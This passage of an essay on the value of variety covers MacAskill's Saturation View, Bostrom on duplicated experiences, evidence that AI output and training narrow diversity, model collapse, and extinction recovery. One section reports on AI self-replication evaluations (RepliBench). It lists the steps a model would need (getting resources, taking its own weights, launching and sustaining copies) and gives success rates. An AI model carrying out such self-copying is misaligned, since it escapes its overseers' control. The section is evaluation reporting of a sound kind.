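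MacAskill accepts the first step of the argument, because it raises welfare without changing anyone's type of life, and on the Saturation View that is always an improvement. He rejects the second step, because he denies that three happy sailors are as good as a sailor, a violinist and a mathematician who are equally happy. He keeps Anonymity only for worlds that match in types of life as well as in welfare.

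He can't keep the full Pareto principle either. If the violinist and the mathematician could themselves have lived the sailor's life, both worlds contain the same three people, and Pareto alone implies that Homogeneity is better. Choosing Variety makes some of them worse off and none better off. The violinist, for example, loses a unit of welfare for the sake of a more varied universe. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pressed this objection, and MacAskill answers it in his Forethought follow-up.

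MacAskill replies that anyone who prefers Variety has already accepted this, because the preference concerns the pattern of the whole world. Strict Pareto would also rule out any value in art, knowledge or nature beyond what they do for people, so the objection isn't specific to variety. But someone who thinks only welfare matters will reject those other values too. Equality raises a similar problem. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, note that a theory that values equality could in principle violate Pareto, since making a well-off person happier can increase inequality, but that people generally want egalitarian theories to respect Pareto anyway.

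MacAskill's other reply returns to choices within a life. Someone who chooses many wonderful experiences over endless repeats of the best one makes some moments of her life less good than they could have been. At one of those moments she might complain, but MacAskill thinks the complaint misses the value of the whole life. The trouble with the comparison is that she gets to live the rest of that life too, whereas the violinist never gets to live the mathematician's.

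### Why some people welcome identical bliss

Some readers told MacAskill that Homogeneity really is the best possible future. On the total view, one reason to agree is that joy is good because of how it feels to the person who has it, and it feels no weaker because someone else has felt it before. A woman's life does not matter less because it closely resembles her twin sister's. Even if an outsider might find 10^50 copies of one life monotonous, the people living it would not experience that monotony.

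Defenders of the total view can also question the comparison with a single life. People tire of repetition because they remember. If you forgot a film completely after each viewing, the twentieth viewing would be as good as the first, and it would be less obvious why you should ever switch to a slightly worse film. Each copy in Homogeneity is in the same position as that viewer. MacAskill asks people to set boredom aside, and many would still want variety, but they may find it hard to imagine repetition without boredom.

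All of this assumes that a second copy adds a second experience. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences, a view he calls Duplication, or share one, which he calls Unification. If Unification is true, a universe of identical blissful minds contains no more bliss than one such mind does, and the total view gives no reason to build it.

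Bostrom's first argument for Duplication is about pain. Under Unification, copying a brain in agony would create no additional agony, so suffering would be no reason to object to it. Torturing someone would also be less wrong, or not wrong at all, if an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed somewhere else. Bostrom finds this far-fetched.

Unification becomes even harder to believe if the universe is infinite, as he thought quite likely. Random processes would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we do. Under Unification, we could never cause any pain or pleasure, because every experience would already exist.

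He also argues that Unification would make it hard to learn from evidence. The radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin. In a big enough universe, some observers will mistakenly measure 3.1, but far more will measure 2.7, so a reading of 2.7 is good evidence of the true temperature. Under Unification, each distinct experience occurs once, however many brains have it. There are presumably as many possible ways to experience a reading of 3.1 as a reading of 2.7, so neither reading would be experienced more often.

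Bostrom found only one published defence of Unification, by Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines a surgeon who swaps the parts of two identical brains on an operating table, one at a time. You never seem to move, yet your brain's matter ends up on the other side, so he concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom answers that this is a puzzle about personal identity. At every stage there are still two brains and, as far as the scenario shows, two experiences.

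For digital minds, it can be hard to say when one experience becomes two. Bostrom imagines splitting every wire and component of a computer lengthwise while it runs a conscious program. Drawing an imaginary line down each wire doesn't create a second mind, and neither does moving the halves apart if they are already insulated. So the second mind must appear when the insulation is added, because only then could each half keep running by itself if the other received different inputs. If the builders instead doubled each small component and rejoined the outputs, there would still be one mind. He argues that some intermediate cases contain a fractional number of experiences. A civilisation that wanted to maximise bliss would need to settle such questions before it could count its population.

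Duplication doesn't settle how much the second experience is worth. A contributor to the forum discussion *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* treats this as a separate question, asking whether two identical streams of experience might be less than twice as valuable as one. MacAskill thinks they are, but that the difference is noticeable only when there are very many copies. Bostrom's arguments refute the idea that copies add nothing, but not the idea that each additional copy adds less value.

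### Varied and uniform hells

His argument about torture is still a problem for the Saturation View. MacAskill describes a Diverse Hell, in which Satan tortures each of an enormous number of people in a different way, and a Uniform Hell, which contains the same number of copies of the worst-off person from Diverse Hell. Everyone in Uniform Hell suffers at least as much as anyone in Diverse Hell. Yet if suffering saturates as happiness does, Uniform Hell can be better than Diverse Hell.

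MacAskill weakly shares the intuition that variety makes hell worse. Dante's hell and the Buddhist hells contain many different torments, but he admits that this may be because punishments have to fit sins. Sisyphus's punishment, however, is terrible partly because he must roll the same boulder forever.

The view also has a worse implication, which MacAskill calls "cheap suffering". In the nine-cell model, suppose that each of the four cells reached by a bad life of a corner type already has a negative intensity of 9,999. Another such life, a tortured one with welfare −4, adds one unit to each cell and reduces the value of the world by about 0.00000004. A single barely good life with welfare 0.001, in a central cell with no positive light, adds about 0.001. Each of the four cells is already within 0.0001 of its limit, so no number of further tortured lives could subtract more than 0.0004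 in total. On this view, it would therefore be right to create any number of these tortured people if that were necessary to create one person whose life is barely worth living.

He considers several ways out:

- Suffering could simply add up without limit. But happiness would still have a maximum, so preventing extreme suffering could outweigh everything else. A guaranteed billion galaxies of suffering could then be better than a billion billion galaxies of bliss with a minuscule chance of a vast number of lives just barely not worth living.
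- All suffering could count as one type. Diverse Hell would then be no worse than a uniform hell with the same total suffering. However, all suffering would now saturate together, so even a wholly new kind of torture would count for little in a world that already contained enough pain of other kinds.
- Saturation could set in only at astronomical amounts of suffering. This would make cheap suffering very rare, but still possible in principle.

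MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against his view. He also argues that any theory with a limit on how bad things can get has a similar problem once we are uncertain how much suffering already exists. That is a good reason to doubt bounded theories, but it doesn't apply to the total view, which is unbounded.

### Lives in other galaxies

Similar problems arise for good lives in an infinite universe, where every good type may already be saturated, so that nothing anyone does can raise the total. Bostrom's objection to Unification, that ethics should not become pointless because the universe is large, applies here almost unchanged. MacAskill's infinitely small improvements avoid that result by breaking ties between worlds that are otherwise equally good. They would rarely affect decisions in practice, because if there is even a small chance that the universe is finite, the ordinary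 gains in that case outweigh any infinitely small ones.

The total view has its own difficulties with infinity, because adding a happy life to an infinite total leaves the total unchanged. But its defenders can compare two worlds person by person and add up the differences, an approach that Tarsney and Thomas describe. If two infinite worlds are identical except that a doctor cures one patient in the second, the second is better by whatever the patient gains. On the Saturation View, we can't value that gain without knowing what exists elsewhere.

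A theory is *separable* if its ranking of two outcomes does not depend on people who would exist in both at the same level of welfare. Separability seems reasonable, since you do not need to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were to decide whether to have a child. The Saturation View has to reject separability because whether a life adds variety depends on what else exists.

Tarsney and Thomas show that large numbers can soften this problem for some other theories. Average utilitarianism, for example, ranks worlds by average welfare. Let $Z$ be the background population that exists whatever we do, and $X$ the people we might add, with bars for average welfare. Adding $X$ changes the overall average by

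$$\frac{|X|\,(\overline{X}-\overline{Z})}{|X|+|Z|}.$$

When $Z$ is huge, the denominator is almost the same for every option. The best option is then the one with the largest $|X|(\overline{X}-\overline{Z})$, which we get by subtracting the background average from each new person's welfare and adding up the results. Each life now counts separately, and the background matters only through its fixed average. By a very conservative estimate, about 6.6×10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, so the background population may well be large enough for this to hold.

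Their theorems cover theories that look only at how many individuals have each level of welfare, so they don't apply to the Saturation View. A similar result does hold for it: against a large fixed background, the value of each small addition is almost independent of the others, but it depends on the type of experience added. In the nine-cell model, if distant aliens already supply one cell with an intensity of 9, a little extra happiness in that cell is worth only a hundredth as much as in a dark cell. A doctor choosing between two patients could then have reason to treat the one whose pleasures were rarer in other galaxies.

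MacAskill replies that if each type reaches only a tiny part of the space, aliens will usually have no effect on the value of human lives. He also replies that if saturation sets in late, the theory will closely match the total view in any ordinary world. With one function he suggests, value at half the maximum brightness is still proportional to intensity to within about one part in 10,000. He adds that if perfect replicas of ancient Egypt had already existed trillions of times, it would seem natural to prefer creating something new. These replies make the problem rare, unless the universe contains enormous numbers of people much like us.

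Someone might prefer to ignore everything outside the part of the future we can affect. Tarsney and Thomas give an example in which this leads average utilitarians to a worse outcome. An early agent chooses between a short life at welfare 0 that ends before a second agent acts, and a later life at −1. The second agent then chooses between creating three people at 5 and one person at 6. If the early agent chooses the life at 0, her successor ignores it as past and creates the one person at 6, for an overall average of 3. If she chooses the life at −1, her successor counts it and creates the three people at 5, for an average of 3.5, so she chooses the life at −1. Both agents would have preferred the life at 0 followed by the three people at 5, but they fail to bring this about even though they share a theory and have perfect information.

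### The measure of similarity and the nature of welfare

The Saturation View also needs a measure of how similar experiences are. MacAskill bases this measure on moral judgement, which leaves a great deal undecided. If the measure is coarse, one rich life that includes friendship, science, sport, art and love covers most of the important kinds of experience, and a universe of its copies loses little. If the measure is very fine, even a monk who paints only herons adds something new, and so does another who paints only storks, so the theory seems to reward accumulating minor variations. The total view needs a contested measure too, since it must compare different people's welfare, but the Saturation View needs both measures.

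A reader of MacAskill's Forethought follow-up suggests that the puzzle may not arise, because it assumes that a person's welfare depends only on what goes on inside her. On some theories, real relationships are part of welfare, and a relationship with your own clone may be worth less than one with somebody different. The best-off person in Variety presumably has friends who do not exist in Homogeneity. There, she is either deceived about them or knows only copies of herself, so it is unclear whether she is as well off.

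If that is right, the best future on the total view would contain varied communities, though a civilisation could still copy the best community repeatedly. The reader finds this much less troubling, and thinks that many copies of an improved Earth would not obviously be worse than a more varied universe. People who object to copying as such would still object, but those who objected mainly because they pictured a lonely crowd of clones may not.

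### Insurance against shared failure

Variety can be useful even if these objections are correct. Suppose a farming society depends on one strain of a crop, which has a 10% chance of failing. If it instead grows four strains that each have a 10% chance of failing independently, the chance that all four fail is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. The expected share of the harvest lost is 10% in both cases, so the only benefit is that total failure is less likely.

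This gain shrinks quickly if the strains share a weakness. In the next table, each strain's overall chance of failure is still 0.1, but part of it comes from a single event that destroys all four.

| Chance of the shared event | Chance that all four strains fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0101 |
| 0.05 | 0.0500 |
| 0.1 | 0.1000 |

A shared event with a chance of only 1% makes total failure about a hundred times more likely.

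American maize in 1970 shows how easy it is to miss a shared weakness. A count of the hybrids farmers grew would have shown plenty of variety, but about 85% of the crop carried the same type of cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus. Seed companies liked this type because it stopped plants from producing pollen, so they didn't have to remove the tassels by hand. It also made the plants vulnerable to a new race of a leaf blight fungus, which destroyed about 15% of the national crop. Seed companies soon returned to normal cytoplasm, which they could do because they still had it.

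Variety can also make things worse. If each strain independently has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one of four fails is about 34%. That hardly matters when the remaining strains can make up for the loss. But if any one failure is enough to destroy everything, as when a single hobbyist releases a self-replicating machine, a world with many independent projects is more dangerous than a world with one careful project.

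### Cultural drift and moral bets

Since 2023, Robin Hanson has described a slower kind of shared failure that he calls cultural drift. He argues that the world once contained many small, poor cultures that lived close to famine, disease and conquest. Cultures with harmful norms tended to shrink or disappear, and others copied the more successful cultures. Today, elites around the world share many norms, and their societies are rich and peaceful enough to survive mistakes for a long time. Norms also now change faster. He concludes that selection has weakened while new errors appear more quickly, and he sees falling birth rates as a sign of this.

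The argument is plausible about selection between whole cultures, but people can also correct a norm by noticing its effects and arguing about it. Communication between societies helps people do this, even as it makes the societies more alike. Selection may also resume within a global culture if insular groups with large families, such as the Amish, keep growing while everyone else declines. And norms that survive such competition need not be good, since slavery lasted for thousands of years in a world of many rival cultures.

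Uncertainty about ethics gives another reason for variety. Suppose a civilisation thinks that only one of three kinds of life has value, and that each is equally likely to be the valuable one. If it fills the galaxy with one kind, it has a one-in-three chance of achieving the full value. If it divides the galaxy equally among the three, it is guaranteed a third of that value. The expected value is the same, so dividing the galaxy is better only if the civilisation is averse to risk or if each additional amount of a good thing matters less than the last.

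The case becomes much stronger if the civilisation might learn the answer later. By keeping all three kinds of life going on a small scale and leaving most of the galaxy empty, it could eventually achieve nearly the full value. This is a good reason not to commit too early, but it no longer supports variety once the question is settled.

The same is true of diversity's value as insurance once no risks remain. MacAskill accepts that variety is often useful and that we should sometimes hedge against being wrong about morality, but thinks Homogeneity still seems worse after allowing for both. His critics can reply that people learned to distrust uniformity in a world where uniform things tend to fail, and that this distrust may persist even when a philosopher stipulates that nothing will go wrong.

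If the critics are right, a loss of variety can cause a catastrophe but cannot be one. Suppose a society goes from four independent crop strains to one, and each strain has a 0.1 chance of failing. Its chance of total crop failure rises from 0.0001 to 0.1. On this view, the society has taken a terrible risk, but the catastrophe would be the famine. If the last strain never fails, the society has lost nothing that mattered in itself.

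## Whether today's AI systems reduce variety

Researchers can measure whether AI is already reducing variety, even if people disagree about whether variety has value in itself. AI systems might produce uniform output, people who use them might then produce more uniform work, and new systems that learn from the output of old ones might become less varied with each generation. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. For example, a chatbot that gives everyone the same joke about coffee makes human humour less varied only if people repeat the joke.

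### How alike the answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) present the best-known evidence of uniform output in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 questions that real users had asked a chatbot and that have no single right answer, such as requests for a motto or a product description. They chose 100 of these and had 25 language models answer each one 50 times, with settings that allow a good deal of randomness.

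The researchers compared the answers using an embedding model, a program that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each pair of answers gets a similarity score, with 1 for identical texts. In 79% of cases, the 50 answers that one model gave to one question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

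It is hard to know whether 0.8 is high. Jiang and colleagues compare it with random pairs of answers to different questions, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two sensible answers to the same question will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They therefore looked at pairs of answers that express different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The answers in that study are still unusually similar, but much less so than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

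Metaphors about time show how much the measured variety of answers depends on the counting method. Jiang and colleagues described the answers as forming two groups, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave nearly the same request to 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver, with many rarer comparisons. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2, but some answers listed several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one, the effective number was 1.9. The two-group description was therefore wrong, but the answers were more concentrated on a single idea than it suggested. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

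People might give the same answer, because they have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to check, but did not use the answers because they suspected that AI had written most of them. On standard creativity tests, Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, found that answers from different models resemble one another much more than answers from different people do. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared AI-written and human survey answers about how drone operators should handle personal data. The AI-written answers had an average similarity of 0.535, against 0.347 for the human ones. But the typical AI answer mentioned four themes, while the typical human answer mentioned only one. The AI answers were also more than twice as long, which may explain some of their similarity.

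Researchers disagree about whether models are becoming more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) finds that the creative answers of different model families grew steadily more alike over three years. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares models from five families released between 2024 and 2026, using 25 measures of wording, grammar, layout and content. An embedding score also showed convergence, with the distance between models falling by 10%. But a measure that matches answers sentence by sentence showed the models moving 9.6% apart, and its results were closer to human judgements of whether two answers mean the same thing. On most of the measures that changed clearly, each model had become more repetitive while different models had grown less alike.

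As with Leinster's butterflies, the choice of similarity measure can reverse the result. It also affects how reassuring the growing number of models in use should be. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) reports that the effective number of models in use on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, rose 2.4-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. This figure treats all models as completely different, so the gain in variety is smaller if they give similar answers.

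### How training narrows the answers

A model that has only learned to predict text is called a base model. To make it useful, developers usually train it to imitate good answers and then to produce answers that human raters or other models prefer. Most studies find that this later training reduces variety.

One cause is that raters like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of answers in which raters had judged both equally correct, and found that raters tended to call the more typical answer more helpful. (Typical here means more probable according to a base model.) Typical answers may also be clearer, so this preference need not be pure bias, but training on it narrows the output either way. If several answers are equally good and a base model gives answer $y$ with probability $p(y)$, the fully trained model gives it with probability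 proportional to

$$p(y)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is how strongly raters favour typical text, and $\beta$ is how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose a base model tells three equally funny jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If $\gamma$ is 3, the trained model tells them 78%, 17% and 5% of the time. The effective number of jokes at order 2 falls from 2.6 to 1.6, even though raters only mildly preferred typical text and never rejected any of the jokes.

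Preference training can't be the whole explanation, because much of the variety can disappear before that stage begins. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed versions of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish every stage of its training. The table shows what percentage of the base model's variety of meaning each stage removed.

| Version | Imitating answers | Learning preferences | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
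|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety while learning to imitate about 2.3 million examples generated by two other models. The Instruct version started from this narrowed model and trained on examples from more sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost variety.

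*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues that a model's most common answers are already present in the base model. The researchers trained a base model on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors that showed it the format but never mentioned time or rivers. When asked for a metaphor about time, it still chose a river more often than anything else. They then added an example that compared time to a sandwich, but the model did not pick up the comparison and wrote about rivers in 48% of its answers. It learned the sandwich metaphor only after the researchers had repeated the example five to seven times. This fits the formula above, in which training makes the base model's most likely answers even more likely, but it also shows that enough unusual examples can change which answer is most likely.

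Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues found that narrowing among correct answers accounted for only 38% of the lost variety on one set of programming problems, and the rest came from removing wrong answers. On a test of following instructions, narrowing among correct answers accounted for 83%. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) cites a study of programming tasks in which preference training increased the variety of meaning among valid answers, mainly because more answers were valid. Further training also doesn't always narrow a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models are more varied than the data they are meant to match, and that training on examples can correct both too much and too little variety.

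### Getting the variety back

The simplest remedy is to change the prompt. In verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks a model for several answers and their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time, and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. When asked for an American state, models that had repeatedly named California and Texas now named each state about as often as it appears in a large collection of training text.

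The probabilities may not be necessary, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that the method does about as well as a plain request for all possible answers, or slightly worse. Spreading answers more evenly also doesn't always produce more ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests for metaphors, the share of answers using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, excluding answers they could not classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. In *IDEAFix* (2026), special prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the models' solutions still clustered around digital technology.

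Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use cannot solve the problem by themselves. But their main test was to stop a model from reasoning step by step before it answered, which is weak evidence about whether better prompts would help. Developers can also alter the model itself. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) restored selected layers of three families of trained models to their original state, which substantially increased variety with little loss of quality. For image generators, *ReNFT* (2026) reports a 55–59% gain in diversity with about a 1% loss in the score the training was meant to maximise.

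Restoring old layers requires a copy of the base model, just as the recovery of American maize after 1970 depended on seed companies still having normal cytoplasm. A developer who keeps the old files can easily undo the narrowing, but someone who has only the finished model must rely on prompts or further training.

### Human writing and research

In an early experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), stories written with AI ideas were more alike than stories written without them. About 300 people wrote very short stories, some alone and others with the option of getting one or more starting ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as better and more creative, especially when the writer was less creative to begin with. Uniform chatbot output need not make human work uniform, however, because people choose, edit and ignore what a chatbot gives them.

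An experiment by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, published the same year, suggests that AI's effect on variety depends on the type of model. People wrote argumentative essays alone, with a base model, or with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences. Only the essays written with InstructGPT became measurably less varied. This connects the loss of variety in training to a loss of variety in human work, though only for one task and models that are now very old. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, a 2026 paper on the names that models give their characters, surveys later research, including a finding that groups come up with more similar ideas when they use AI. It also cites evidence that the gap between humans and models depends on the task, and that prompts explain more of the differences in originality than the choice of model does.

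Another experiment found that AI can increase variety. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) showed more than 800 people a set of earlier ideas before asking for their own, and varied how many of those ideas came from ChatGPT. When many did, individual ideas were no more creative, but the ideas as a whole became more diverse. One possible reason is that these people saw the AI's ideas alongside other people's, whereas many of Doshi and Hauser's writers started from the suggestions of a single model. If so, AI's effect on variety depends on whether people add it to their existing sources or use it to replace them.

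The largest study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), later accepted by Nature, examines 41.3 million natural science papers from several eras of AI. Scientists who use AI gain professionally, but AI adoption is associated with a 4.63% contraction in the range of topics that scientists collectively study and a 22% fall in their engagement with one another's work. The paper attributes this to research moving towards areas that already have the most data.

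The sample begins well before chatbots, so this narrowing is different from everyone copying the same phrases. A chemist may use machine learning to answer a new question and still join the many researchers already working on problems with good data. The comparison is also observational. Scientists in data-rich fields have more reason to adopt AI, and some might have worked on the same topics without it. A contraction of under 5% leaves most of science's breadth intact, though the figure doesn't measure whether the neglected topics were important.

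### Learning from copies

AI-written text also ends up in the data that developers use to train new models. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in Nature that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models undergo what researchers call model collapse, in which they first lose the rare parts of the original data and then degenerate.

Variety can be lost through chance alone. Suppose a collection of 100 sentences has four types, with 40, 30, 20 and 10 sentences. Each new generation consists of 100 sentences drawn at random from the one before, and a sentence can be drawn more than once. The draws don't favor any type, but small random changes accumulate, and a type that disappears can never return. A type with only one sentence among the 100 would have a 37% chance (0.99^100) of vanishing in the first generation.

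Let $H$ be the chance that two sentences picked at random are of different types. It starts at 0.70, which corresponds to an effective number of 3.3. With $N$ sentences in each generation, its average value after $t$ generations is

$$H_t = H_0\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^t.$$

The table compares this with what happens if each generation includes some sentences from the original collection, or draws on everything so far.

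| Generations | Replace everything | 1% original | 10% original | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

If each generation completely replaces the last, only one type eventually remains. Keeping one original sentence in every hundred preserves about two-thirds of the variety indefinitely. If everything is kept, the total loss stays below 1%, because each new generation makes up a smaller part of the whole.

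With a million sentences instead of a hundred, the losses in the first column would take 10,000 times as long. A systematic preference reduces variety in a large collection much faster than chance does. If each generation also favoured typical sentences as strongly as the model in the joke example, the most common type would go from 40% to 93% in two generations, however large the collection was.

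Theoretical work broadly agrees that the effect of training on synthetic data depends on whether real data is kept. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when synthetic data replaces all earlier data, and cites results showing that adding synthetic data to the original data can keep models stable. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds that keeping even 1% real data qualitatively changes the outcome. Full replacement, the worst case, is also the least realistic, because developers have little reason to delete their old data.

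The remaining debate is about training on mixtures of real and synthetic data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grows, but also says that carefully accumulating data avoids catastrophic outcomes. Both claims can be true because a model can stop improving without losing what it has already learned. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) suggests that models may need fresh real data at every stage to remain reliable in the long run. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) stresses keeping the proportion of real data high enough. The failed attempt to collect human metaphors shows how this could become harder as AI-written text spreads.

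Average scores can hide the losses. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), a model trained on accumulated synthetic mathematics problems got better at skills it already had and worse at its weak ones. Models may likewise get worse at languages with few speakers online, because these make up little of the training data. Keeping the original data would preserve what is already recorded of these languages, but it would not replace the new writing people might have produced in them if AI tools had worked better.

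### Programs that copy themselves

An AI model is also a set of files, which a computer can copy exactly. The UK government's AI Security Institute has studied whether models could spread copies of themselves without human help. Its 2025 evaluation, RepliBench, divided the task into obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's own files, starting a copy on another computer and keeping it running. The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in nine of the 20 on the hardest versions.

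The institute concluded that these models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, because they struggled with some of the necessary steps. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the success rate on its self-replication tests at about 60%, up from 5% in 2023. The institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. It is easier for a model to pass the steps separately in a controlled setting than to complete all of them while people try to stop it. But these scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

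Even a model that passed every test would be very different from grey goo. Drexler's replicators build their own machinery out of whatever they consume, while a copied program needs a computer that somebody has already built. A program that doubled every hour could have a billion copies after 30 hours, but only if it found a billion suitable computers. The largest models need expensive specialised chips that use a lot of electricity. The chips' owners can switch them off once they notice something wrong, and they have good reason to look, since the copies would take up capacity that customers pay for.

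These limits are weaker for small models that run on ordinary computers, because copies could be hard to find and remove. They would also be weaker if machines built and ran chip factories and power stations with little human involvement. A self-copying AI might then come closer to the paperclip maximiser, but expanding the industry it needed would still be harder than copying the program.

Identical copies of AI models are already common because companies run the same model on many computers at once to serve paying customers. Like the maize plants with the same cytoplasm, the copies have the same weaknesses, even if no AI ever copies itself.

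### From narrow answers to a uniform future

Some of the answers about time are nearly as uniform as a future of endless copies would be, but they all respond to a single request. The measured contraction in science is less than 5%. For either to lead to a uniform civilisation, the narrowing would have to spread through most of what people do and continue after they noticed it.

The loss of variety would also have to become much harder to reverse. Developers can still return to base models and original data, users can ask for more than one answer, and people can write without AI. There is therefore very little evidence that today's systems are causing a permanent collapse.

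The evidence gives more support to the claim that variety could decline without anyone wanting it to. Writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment produced better stories by using AI, scientists who adopted it advanced their careers, and raters preferred familiar answers. In each case, the people choosing benefited, while the loss of variety was spread over everyone else. MacAskill's example of people who all settle on the same best life is the same problem on a far larger scale. The means of restoring variety do not help if nobody has a reason to use them. Readers might begin to pay more for unusual stories once typical ones became dull, but the story and essay experiments were too short to show whether they would.

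## Whether lost variety can return

A loss of variety must be permanent to count as existential. A developer can reload an old version of a model in an afternoon. Extinct species cannot be brought back, but life on Earth has lost most of its species several times and has become diverse again each time. Whether a loss of variety is permanent depends on what produces new types and on whether anything stops them from appearing.

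### Recovery after mass extinctions

At least 75% of species vanished in each of the five known mass extinctions, according to the evolutionary ecologist John Wiens in Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?*. Palaeontologists estimate how long recovery took from records of when each group first and last appears as a fossil. Jack Sepkoski compiled such a record for the genera and families of marine animals over the past 530 million years. In 2000 James Kirchner and Anne Weil used it to compare the rate at which groups died out with the rate at which new ones appeared. On average, peaks in new groups came about 10 million years after peaks in extinction. The US National Science Foundation reported that this average was the same for extinctions that destroyed most life and for those that destroyed far fewer species.

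However, some periods left much more fossil-bearing rock than others, so a group can seem to appear late because little rock survives from its early years. When other researchers later adjusted for this, the 10-million-year lag across the whole record disappeared. Long recoveries after mass extinctions remained, as a co-author of the 2000 paper notes in a comment on the researcher profile page *About Christopher Michael Lowery*.

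The worst case is the end-Permian extinction, 252 million years ago, which killed perhaps 90% of marine species. *The timing and nature of marine ecosystem recovery*, a 2026 review, estimates that global diversity took 5 million years or more to recover. Taken at face value, Sepkoski's record shows diversity returning to its old level only in the Middle Jurassic, more than 75 million years after the extinction. Methods that correct for uneven sampling put the return in the Middle Triassic, within about 15 million years of the extinction.

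Douglas Erwin and Shuzhong Shen think life recovered much faster than that. In the interview *Mass extinctions, their causes and consequences*, they cite fossils from Guiyang in China that include fish, molluscs and arthropods and date from only a million years after the extinction. But one rich community doesn't show that the whole world had recovered, because local diversity can return before regional diversity does. *Rebuilding Biodiversity of Patagonian Marine Molluscs after the End-Cretaceous Mass Extinction* reports that after the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, the diversity of individual offshore samples recovered in under about 500,000 years, while the region's total diversity stayed below its old level for the whole of the next geological stage.

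Slow recoveries have two main explanations. *The main stage of recovery after the end-Permian mass extinction* describes one, in which the oceans stayed too hot, acidic or short of oxygen for life to diversify. In the other, existing species help create opportunities for new ones, so diversification slows when too few species are left. The second would be more worrying for a nearly uniform world, because the lack of variety would itself delay recovery.

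A recovery of 10 million years would take up only 1% of the billion years that the Earth may remain habitable. But Kirchner points out that it would probably outlast the human species, so the loss could be permanent for us even if it is temporary for life on Earth.

### The dispute over present extinctions

Biologists disagree about whether people are now causing a sixth mass extinction. A 2023 study of 5,400 genera of vertebrates, excluding fish, found that losses were accelerating and concluded that a mass extinction was under way. Kristen Saban and Wiens replied with data on a much wider range of plants and animals. Discover magazine reports that they found 102 genera had died out in 500 years. Most of these lived only on islands. The worst decades were the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s, according to KEYT, a Californian news station. In October 2025 the pair published an analysis of 912 documented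 extinctions. *What a new analysis of extinction data tells us* (2025) summarises their finding that losses surged through the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, then declined.

According to The Spectator's *Is extinction going extinct?* (2025), Robert Cowie of the University of Hawaii objected that playing down a sixth mass extinction helps those who would happily let one happen. This is a reason to be careful about how people use the finding, but it doesn't show that the finding is wrong. Saban and Wiens themselves give a better reason for caution. Recent extinctions have mostly struck island animals, often because of invasive species, while about 90% of known species live on the mainland, where the usual threat is habitat loss. Extinctions over the past 500 years may therefore be a poor guide to future ones.

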